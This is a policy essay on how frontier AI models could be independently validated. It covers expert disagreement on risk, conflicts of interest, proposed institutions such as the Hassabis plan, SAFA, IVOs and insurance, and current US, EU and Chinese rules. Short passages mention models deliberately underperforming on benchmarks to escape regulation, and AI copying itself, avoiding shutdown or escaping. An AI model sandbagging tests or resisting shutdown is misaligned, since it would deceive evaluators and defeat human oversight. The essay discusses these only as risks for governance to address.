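Even perfectly honest experts would disagree about AI risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5%. Between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and they answered in late 2023, before AI agents could do much.

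If 45% of the field put the risk at 10% or more, most members of a randomly drawn panel of five would hold that view about 41% of the time. The verdict would therefore depend heavily on who was drawn, and an official who knew the candidates' views could decide it by selecting the members.

AI experts don't necessarily know much about AI risk. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal would give an AI system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The least concerned participants tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Safety researchers might attribute the lack of concern to unfamiliarity, but it is just as likely that people who aren't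 worried don't read about the risks.

More discussion doesn't necessarily help. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Half were AI experts worried about the risk, and half were sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records. After weeks of reading and debate, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither had moved much. (Bak-Coleman counts the institute among the groups that effective altruists fund, which gives some idea of how hard it is to find a referee without ties.)

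All these surveys predate the incidents of 2026. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that those incidents and the speed of recent progress have persuaded a number of researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down soon. A survey today might well produce higher numbers. Cotra also calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", with no settled methods for measuring it. This probably explains much of the spread in the surveys' results.

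### Who decides how much risk is tolerable?

Suppose the experts did agree, and told a government that releasing a model carried a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and would otherwise save 1,000 lives through better medicine. The expected loss is 100 lives, so release would save lives on average. But people might reasonably refuse to accept any such chance of a catastrophe, even for a larger expected gain. They might also object that the patients who benefit live mostly in rich countries while everyone shares the danger, or that nobody consulted them. Machine learning experts have no special knowledge of how to answer these objections.

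Britain had this argument over nuclear power. In 1987 Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B public inquiry, recommended that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that the public and Parliament could debate them. It did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988). It suggested that industry should not expose any member of the public to an annual risk of death above one in 10,000, and that most people would accept an annual risk below one in a million without further precautions. Between those levels, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

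For illustration, we can apply these limits to the estimates from *Roots of Disagreement*, assuming that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone and that the risk is spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100. The worried group's 20% then becomes an annual risk of about one in 345, nearly 30 times the upper limit. The sceptics' 0.12% becomes about one in 64,000, which is within the limit but about 16 times the level that needs no further precautions. Even on the sceptics' figure, a regulator that treated AI like a nuclear plant would require every reasonably practicable safeguard.

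The regulator's choice of estimate matters a great deal, and it isn't purely technical either. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer, is about 1.5%. A cautious government might use the highest credible estimate and require developers to prove it wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence we should demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be mistaken. We need more evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. An evaluator who declares a model's risk "low" has likewise judged how much evidence is enough, given the harm a mistake could cause.

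Experts' attitudes are also a poor guide to everyone else's. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected this.

AI developers mostly set their own limits on risk. Even the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote, leaves each signatory to define the level of risk it will accept. The case for giving this decision to a legislature, or to a regulator that answers to one, is that the people exposed to the danger can vote the legislature out. Politicians may be ignorant, short-sighted or beholden to donors, and they often prefer a vague word such as "unreasonable" to a number they would have to defend. But they don't need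 to understand how a model works to decide what chance of disaster is too high, who should bear that risk, and who has the burden of proof when experts disagree. Experts can then estimate whether a given model is under the limit and explain how sure they are.

### Choosing and managing the experts

Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. Those who didn't have to disclose this suggested about $20 on average, while those who had to disclose it suggested about $24. The volunteers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

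Readers may also ignore disclosures. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019), by Leslie John and colleagues, describes a trial covering nearly 1,500 manuscripts at a medical journal. Reviewers who saw the authors' declarations rated the papers no differently from reviewers who didn't.

Disclosure works better when experts can still get rid of the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who had to disclose a conflict often avoided it when they were free to. An AI evaluator can likewise sell shares or turn down consulting work to avoid having a conflict to disclose. A conflict that arises from a marriage is harder to remove, so the sensible course is recusal.

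Bak-Coleman recommends the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology as a model. Under these rules, a panellist with a relevant tie can join the discussion but is recused from voting on the recommendations the tie affects. A tie to a competitor of the company concerned also counts as relevant.

The FDA's drug panels show how experts with financial ties vote when few recuse themselves. Peter Lurie and colleagues' *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (2006) examined 221 meetings. At least one member disclosed a conflict in 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members recused themselves. Excluding the conflicted members would have made the votes somewhat less favourable to the drugs without changing any result. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) found that the type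 of tie mattered. Members with no financial ties voted for the drug about 52% of the time. Members with ties only to its maker did so 63% of the time, but those with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no bias. If AI is similar, an evaluator with ties to four labs may be safer than one with ties to a single lab.

Waiting periods address the conflicts of interest that arise when experts move between evaluators and developers. Since 2002, US law has barred an audit firm from auditing a company whose finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. A similar one-year ban on joining a developer after evaluating it would be easy to enforce, but AI companies pay so well that the ban might deter the best candidates from becoming evaluators. A one-year ban on evaluating a developer after working there would be worse, because a researcher's knowledge of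 the developer's methods is out of date by then.

Balanced panels and adversarial review deal with beliefs, which neither recusal nor waiting can remove. The debate organised by the Forecasting Research Institute hardly changed anyone's estimates, but the two sides identified evidence that would change them. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Opponents on the same panel could usefully identify such evidence, but both sides would have to trust the evaluator.

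When a panel can't agree, it can publish the disagreement. The FDA records each adviser's vote, so the public could see in 2021 that the agency had approved aducanumab against nearly unanimous advice. Published dissent gives companies and politicians an excuse to pick the expert who suits them, but a forced consensus would hide disagreement that a government needs to know about before it decides how cautious to be.

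### Climate and AI panels

Governments help define the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries line by line, while scientists assess the evidence. The panel aims to inform policy without prescribing it. In Paris in 2015, governments chose to hold warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C, then asked the IPCC what the lower limit would involve. AI needs roughly this division of labour, but with assessments that take less time than the IPCC's six or seven years.

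The International AI Safety Report is produced faster and with less government involvement. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs it, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Bengio is hardly neutral, since he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Even so, the report makes no policy recommendations, and it covers the views of experts who find loss of control implausible, those who think it likely, and those in between. A second edition followed in February 2026.

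The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, has 40 members and must report every year. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel, and richer countries fiercely opposed this. Almost everyone wanted to protect it from big technology companies, yet four members have their main jobs at American ones. (The article's author, Tony Oweke, had represented the developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.)

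The panel's preliminary report, in July, quickly raised the problem of values. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the report's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who design and train the systems. Forty experts agreed on that wording, apparently to stay neutral, but Salvaggio argues that the omission makes it easier for policymakers to overlook who is responsible for harm.

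*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy. The resolution that created the AI panel didn't set out how to decide its rules of procedure, because the governments couldn't agree on more detailed rules.

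## What kinds of validating institution have been proposed?

The climate and AI panels advise governments, but they can't inspect a company or stop a release. Most proposals for bodies with those powers follow one of four designs: an industry body that polices its own members, a market of licensed private verifiers, a public agency, or compulsory insurance. The table compares a typical version of each.

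| | Industry body | Licensed market | Public agency | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The body itself | Government sets the goal, verifiers propose the methods | Government | Insurers, as conditions of cover |
| Who tests? | The body, with help from government laboratories | The verifier | Government staff or licensed verifiers | The insurer's inspectors |
| Who pays? | Mostly the member companies | The developer | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The developer, through premiums |
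| Who can block a release? | Nobody, unless a law makes passing compulsory | Nobody directly | The government | Insurers, if they all refuse cover |
| Who can remove the validator? | A supervising agency, if there is one | The licensing agency, or a client that hires another verifier | The president or Congress | A client that changes insurer |

### An industry body on the FINRA model

The usual template for an industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA also licenses brokers, settles disputes and watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees.

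FINRA's power comes from federal law. A brokerage that deals with the public must normally join, and FINRA can fine or expel it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its directors. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body can't hold such power unsupervised. An AI body that could bar a model from the market would probably need similar government review.

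*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (Hassabis, July 2026) proposed an American body of this kind for frontier AI. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of its funding, because the body would have to attract top researchers and pay for large-scale tests. It would write the tests, at first in consultation with the developers, and update them perhaps every quarter. Later it would build secret tests of its own.

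A model would count as "frontier-class" if it scored above a threshold on the body's benchmarks. Amodei's proposal and several of the American bills instead base the threshold on the computing power used in training. A benchmark can catch a small but very capable model that a computing threshold would miss. But a developer knows how much computing power it has used before anyone runs a test, and a model that deliberately underperformed on the benchmarks could escape the rules.

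Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers could deploy a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them, whatever country it came from. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the tests had met that standard. This is a significant gap, because until that decision the companies that pay for the body could ignore its findings. Thirty days is also very little time, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most limited level of audit takes from weeks to a few months.

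Hassabis's plan won support quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed it and that Altman and Musk had called it thoughtful. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a standards body with no government supervisor. 李 explains in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of American reporting, that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Gold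 (2026) notes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

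SAFA would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, certify outside auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. This would make it both a standards writer and an accreditation body in the certification chain. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan's enforcement powers had not emerged either.

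Without government backing, SAFA would resemble the nuclear industry's INPO more than FINRA, and INPO had little success at Peach Bottom until the regulator intervened. SAFA would also be financially fragile. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can withstand the loss of one, but if three companies split SAFA's costs equally, it would lose a third of its budget if one left.

The planners don't expect Meta and many open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA would keep competitors out, since its founders would help decide what every frontier developer must do. Meta's interest in making that argument doesn't make it wrong. Meta and Nvidia have since agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord, as Stan reports, so they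 don't seem to object to all outside checks.

The candidates for scientific adviser show how small the field is. They included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The planners had not yet approached everyone on their list.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and members of standards bodies have broken it before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit, a cheaper competitor they feared, in its electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390, but the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against them in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A similar dispute could arise over an AI standard that made it impractical to release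 a model's weights.

A standards body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. Hydrolevel, the company in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), made a safety device for boilers. A volunteer on one of the society's committees worked for a competitor. He helped draft an official letter suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and his employer's salesmen showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable. SAFA would run the same risk if engineers on loan from Google helped judge a rival's model.

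Fair procedures would reduce this danger. SAFA could open its membership to every developer, limit the founders' share of the votes, publish the evidence for its rules and let companies appeal. Government supervision would help more, because courts have sometimes held that securities law displaces antitrust law where the SEC actively oversees the conduct.

The hardest case is a coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis's body could organise if the danger became serious enough. Competitors who agree to delay their products are restricting supply, and a safety motive may not make that lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A slowdown would therefore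 probably need a statute or a government order. SAFA's ordinary enforcement raises a similar problem, because the more effectively three competitors can punish a fourth, the more their arrangement looks like an illegal boycott.

### A market of licensed verifiers

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a different design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could show they would achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Clark and Hadfield thought governments were too slow and lacked the expertise to write good technical rules for AI. Under their plan, officials would need only enough expertise to check results.

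American bills now usually call such a regulator an independent verification organisation (IVO), and some state laws use the idea too. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a June discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, would have made IVOs compulsory for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

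Under the draft, an organisation that wanted a licence would have to submit a plan to CAISI's director describing its tests, its audit methods and how it would keep them up to date. The director could grant the licence only after finding every element adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Each large developer would then hire an IVO and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would report to the director twice a year, list any limits on its access and judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. If it decided that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that.

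The draft defined safeguards as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The imaginary model that would save 1,000 lives but had a small chance of killing a million people would pass that test, since it would save lives on average. A legislature might well choose a stricter rule, but the draft would leave that political judgement to private companies.

An IVO would recommend corrections but could not stop a release. The developer would report which corrections it had made, "if any". Penalties of up to $1 million a day would apply to failures such as refusing access or misleading the government. A developer would not face a penalty just for rejecting the IVO's advice, but it could face one for breaking its own published safety framework.

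### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Because each developer would choose its IVO, a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. The threat of losing its licence gives a verifier a reason to stay strict, and the incentive calculation used earlier for auditors can show how strong that reason is. Suppose a verifier has k clients who pay equal fees, and an honest but harsh report loses it one client with probability q. If the director catches it softening a report, it loses its licence and all k clients. A verifier that cares only about money will be honest if its chance of getting caught is above q/k.

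If q is 50%, a verifier with one client must face at least a 50% chance of getting caught to stay honest. The required chance falls to about 17% with three clients and about 8% with six. Competition therefore weakens the main penalty, because it spreads clients among more verifiers and leaves each with less to lose. A single verifier with every client would have the most to lose, but the director could hardly revoke its licence without leaving the industry unverified.

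American banks can choose between state and federal regulators, which offers some evidence of how regulators behave when the institutions they supervise can choose between them. State and federal officials take turns examining many state banks, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Marcelo Rezende found in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014) that banks that changed regulator tended to get better ratings than similar banks the new regulator already supervised.

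The most notorious case is the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw. Washington Mutual alone supplied between 12% and 15% of its revenue. The bank failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the agency. Competition for fees may not explain all of the leniency, since state examiners, for instance, may be lenient with local banks because they worry about the local economy. But these regulators were public bodies with no shareholders, and private verifiers would probably feel more pressure to compete for fees.

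The Obernolte–Trahan draft contained some good defences. The director could order an extra audit to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as the colleges in Gujarat repeated the pollution auditors' readings. The director also had to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, even if the IVO had followed its plan faithfully. This is stricter than most professional discipline, which punishes carelessness but not honest mistakes.

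Another provision weakened those defences by making a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The argument for immunity is reasonable, since few firms would verify a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity would leave the licence as almost the only thing an IVO could lose. The scheme was due to expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, and the licence would be worth less as that date approached, so an IVO would have less incentive to protect it.

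### A public agency

Amodei proposed his AI version of the FAA in the same month. He left open whether a government agency would run the tests itself or authorise and inspect private organisations that ran them. In either case, the government could block a model only for one of the four risks he named, and he wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

By then the heads of the leading companies agreed on much of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside tests before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models. Many campaigners agree about the tests but don't want companies to write the rules. In a September letter published by the American advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards and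 to require independent audits.

Congress's proposals have become stronger since June. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes independent audits and incident reports, with requirements tiered by developer size. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) said the higher tiers were based on AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

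*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ mainly in who tests the models and what happens if nobody acts. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs). FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, while MONITOR would keep each advanced model off the market until officials approved it. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.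 The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improved, which would give a coordinated slowdown a legal basis that a private body could not provide.

### Speed, expertise and political control

Critics of a public agency argue that it would be too slow. Most of the SAFE draft's measures, for example, would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Governments can also move fast when they are frightened. According to Axios, American officials improvised regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But companies can't prepare for improvised rules, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply them evenly.

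Expertise is a bigger problem. The FAA's Boeing office had full legal authority over the 737 MAX but didn't understand MCAS. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, plus fees from developers and IVOs, and let it pay specialists outside the usual civil-service scales. But it capped their pay at the vice president's official salary, which is below $300,000, and leading AI companies offer their best researchers far more. An agency can attract some people with interesting work and a sense of duty, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, but one with too few experts might come to rely on the companies it oversees.

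Political control is a real danger. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes requests for CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, made before Congress had given anyone a formal power to block models. Because the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will, a president could use that power to punish a company that had criticised the government, or refuse to use it against a company run by a friend.

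Courts would correct only some of these abuses. A company whose model the agency blocked could sue and make the agency defend its reasons. Members of the public would find it much harder to challenge a decision to approve a model, since judges are reluctant to order agencies to act and nobody yet knows whom a future accident would harm. Publishing the test results with each decision would help with both kinds of error. It would at least show when an official had overruled the evaluators, as the FDA's recorded votes did for aducanumab.

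### Compulsory insurance

Insurance differs from the other designs because the validator would lose its own money if it was wrong. A law could require each frontier developer to carry a certain amount of liability cover. Before selling a policy, the insurer would inspect the company and set a premium based on the risk. It could also attach conditions, such as keeping the biological classifiers on at all times. An insurer that went easy on a dangerous developer would win a client but might later have to pay for the damage, whereas an IVO under the June draft would not have had to pay.

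One encouraging precedent is the Hartford Steam Boiler company, which has insured boilers since 1866 and sends its own engineers to inspect them. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can often regulate better than the government, because they have good data and a direct interest in preventing claims. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers frequently do much less. An insurer that pays for research into prevention can't stop its competitors from copying the results. It can also protect itself more cheaply by excluding a risk or charging more to cover it than by working out how to reduce it.

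AI insurers would also have to set prices with few past claims to go on. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If no insurer offered the required cover, a compulsory insurance law would in effect ban new frontier models, and legislators would come under pressure to lower the requirement.

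The deeper problem is that an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its insurer can pay at most $5 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $5 million. A safeguard that removed the danger for $20 million a year would be worth far more to the public than it cost, but the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

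The worst catastrophes would cause losses far larger than insurers could cover. The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at about $13 million, so a disaster that killed a million people would be a loss of about $13 trillion. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have roughly $700 billion in capital combined. If a disaster destroyed the economy, nobody would be left to pay compensation.

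Nuclear power shows how governments deal with a risk of this kind. When the first commercial reactors were planned in the 1950s, private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover. In 1957 Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which added $500 million from the government and capped the owners' liability at the combined $560 million. Reactor owners now jointly pay for much more cover, but their liability is still capped. The cap made the industry insurable by leaving the public to bear the largest losses, so insurers had less reason to worry about the accidents people feared most.

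*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) suggests a way to restore some of the insurer's incentive. Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become uninsurable disasters. If an AI agent escaped and caused $1 million in damage, but might have caused $100 billion, the developer would pay for the larger risk it had taken. The insurer would then have a reason to prevent near misses. But a jury would have to estimate how close the accident came to catastrophe, and expert witnesses would disagree about that as widely as experts do now.

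### Separating the functions

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a response to the Hassabis plan published nine days after it, argues that the choice among institutional forms matters less than who controls and pays for each part of the work. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, wrote it with Elham Tabassi, former chief AI adviser at NIST, and Kat Duffy, who works on technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations.

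Nguyen and colleagues would divide validation among three sets of organisations. The first would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and would take no money from AI companies. The second would build shared testing equipment and software so that different evaluators' results could be compared. Industry would pay for this, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that already runs AI benchmarks. The third, made up of institutions with a record of serving the public interest, would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing an institution that can handle classified research, such as RAND, with a civil-liberties group such as CDT.

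This division puts industry money where it can probably do the least harm, because a company that funds a secure computer cluster has less influence over the verdict than one that funds the work of deciding what counts as a pass. FINRA addresses the same conflict of interest by requiring public members to outnumber industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public members can develop conflicts of their own over time.

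Some influence would remain even so. Whoever builds the testing software decides what it can record, and engineers on loan from a developer might learn enough about the tests to train for them. Nguyen and colleagues are also vaguer about who would pay the evaluators. They want companies to commit money and access together for several years, so that neither can be quietly withdrawn. That would protect an evaluator from sudden punishment, but the evaluator would still know that the commitment had to be renewed.

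The strongest part of Nguyen and colleagues' essay addresses a problem that the other designs mostly ignore. A body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. The authors want disclosure rules set before the first such finding, because they expect secrecy to spread otherwise. The public would see an overall rating, the company would get the confidential detail, and cleared officials would receive whatever was classified.

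They don't give any of these organisations the power to stop a release. The separation could fit inside any of the four designs, but somebody would still have to decide what to do with a bad result.

### One disputed model under four designs

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron in three weeks. Outside testers ask 80 novices to attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Half of them can use Heron with its classifiers off, and 14 of those 40 succeed. Of the 40 who work without Heron, 8 succeed. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to 34 points.

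The testers call this a warning. The company replies that the result could easily be chance, that real attackers face harder steps, and that the public version will have its classifiers on. A new trial would need about 280 people, and probably several months, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points. Both sides have reasonable arguments, so the outcome depends on what happens to Heron in the meantime.

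Under the voluntary stage of the Hassabis plan, the standards body could ask for a delay and the company could decline. Its competitors, who help fund the body, might press it to wait, but a collective threat to punish it would raise the antitrust problem. In the later, compulsory stage, whether the company had to wait would depend on whether the protocol treated an inconclusive trial as a pass. If that hadn't been decided beforehand, the board would have to decide it while one of its funders was losing money from the delay.

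Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, Heron could go on sale on schedule. The IVO would report its concern to CAISI's director and recommend a larger trial. The director could order another audit to reproduce the result, and the company would have to describe its response, but customers would be using Heron in the meantime. The public might not learn of the dispute, because the draft exempted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests. The company could also look for another IVO if it thought its current one was too cautious.

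An agency with the powers in the MONITOR Act could withhold approval until the new trial was done. The delay would use up a large part of Heron's commercial life and deprive the public of whatever good Heron might have done. Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would probably have found the problem before the company's own staff began to use the model. In either case, the company might then call the White House, and the scientific uncertainty would make it easy for officials to justify whichever answer the president preferred.

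An insurer could raise the premium to reflect the doubt, or insist that only vetted laboratories get access to Heron's biological abilities until the larger trial had finished, without deciding who was right. This is arguably the most sensible response of the four. But the company could ask ten insurers for a price, and the lowest would tend to come from the one that had most underestimated the danger. If that insurer's liability were capped at $5 billion, its price would also leave out most of the harm the testers feared.

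## What outside checks do laws and agreements now require?

No American law in force in December 2026 requires frontier developers to undergo an outside check. Illinois has passed a law that will require one starting in 2028, and bills before Congress would go further. The EU can already inspect the most capable models, and China checks public chatbots before release. New York City has required outside audits of AI hiring tools since 2023, so it is the best place to see whether companies comply.

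| Law or agreement | Status in December 2026 | Who does the outside check? | Can a bad result keep a product off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, audits start in 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Nobody has to | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, rules for auditors due in 2028 and 2029 | An approved or registered auditor, if a company wants an audit | No |
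| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | An auditor the developer hires | Only if the company decides to hold it back |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | A notified body for some systems, nobody for most | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | The AI Office, when it chooses to | Yes, but usually after release |
| China's rules for generative AI | In force | The internet regulator | Yes |
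| New York City's hiring law | In force | An auditor the employer or vendor hires | No |

### Illinois

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to mandate third-party safety audits of frontier models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start a year after the law takes effect.

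An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an annual audit for any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A start-up with less revenue that trained an equally powerful model would have to publish some basic facts about it but would not need an audit.

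The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's main duty, which is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it responds when a model crosses one, and how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. But the Act sets no thresholds of its own. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that doubles a novice's success rate at a step in making a pathogen, and another promises only that senior staff will consider the evidence. The second company could hardly fail its audit. Illinois will require outsiders to verify that companies follow their safety protocols, but not to validate the protocols themselves.

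An auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and must have employed or contracted people who understand frontier safety. Brundage and colleagues found in January that there were no generally accepted criteria for frontier audits, so the first auditors may have to borrow standards from finance or cybersecurity.

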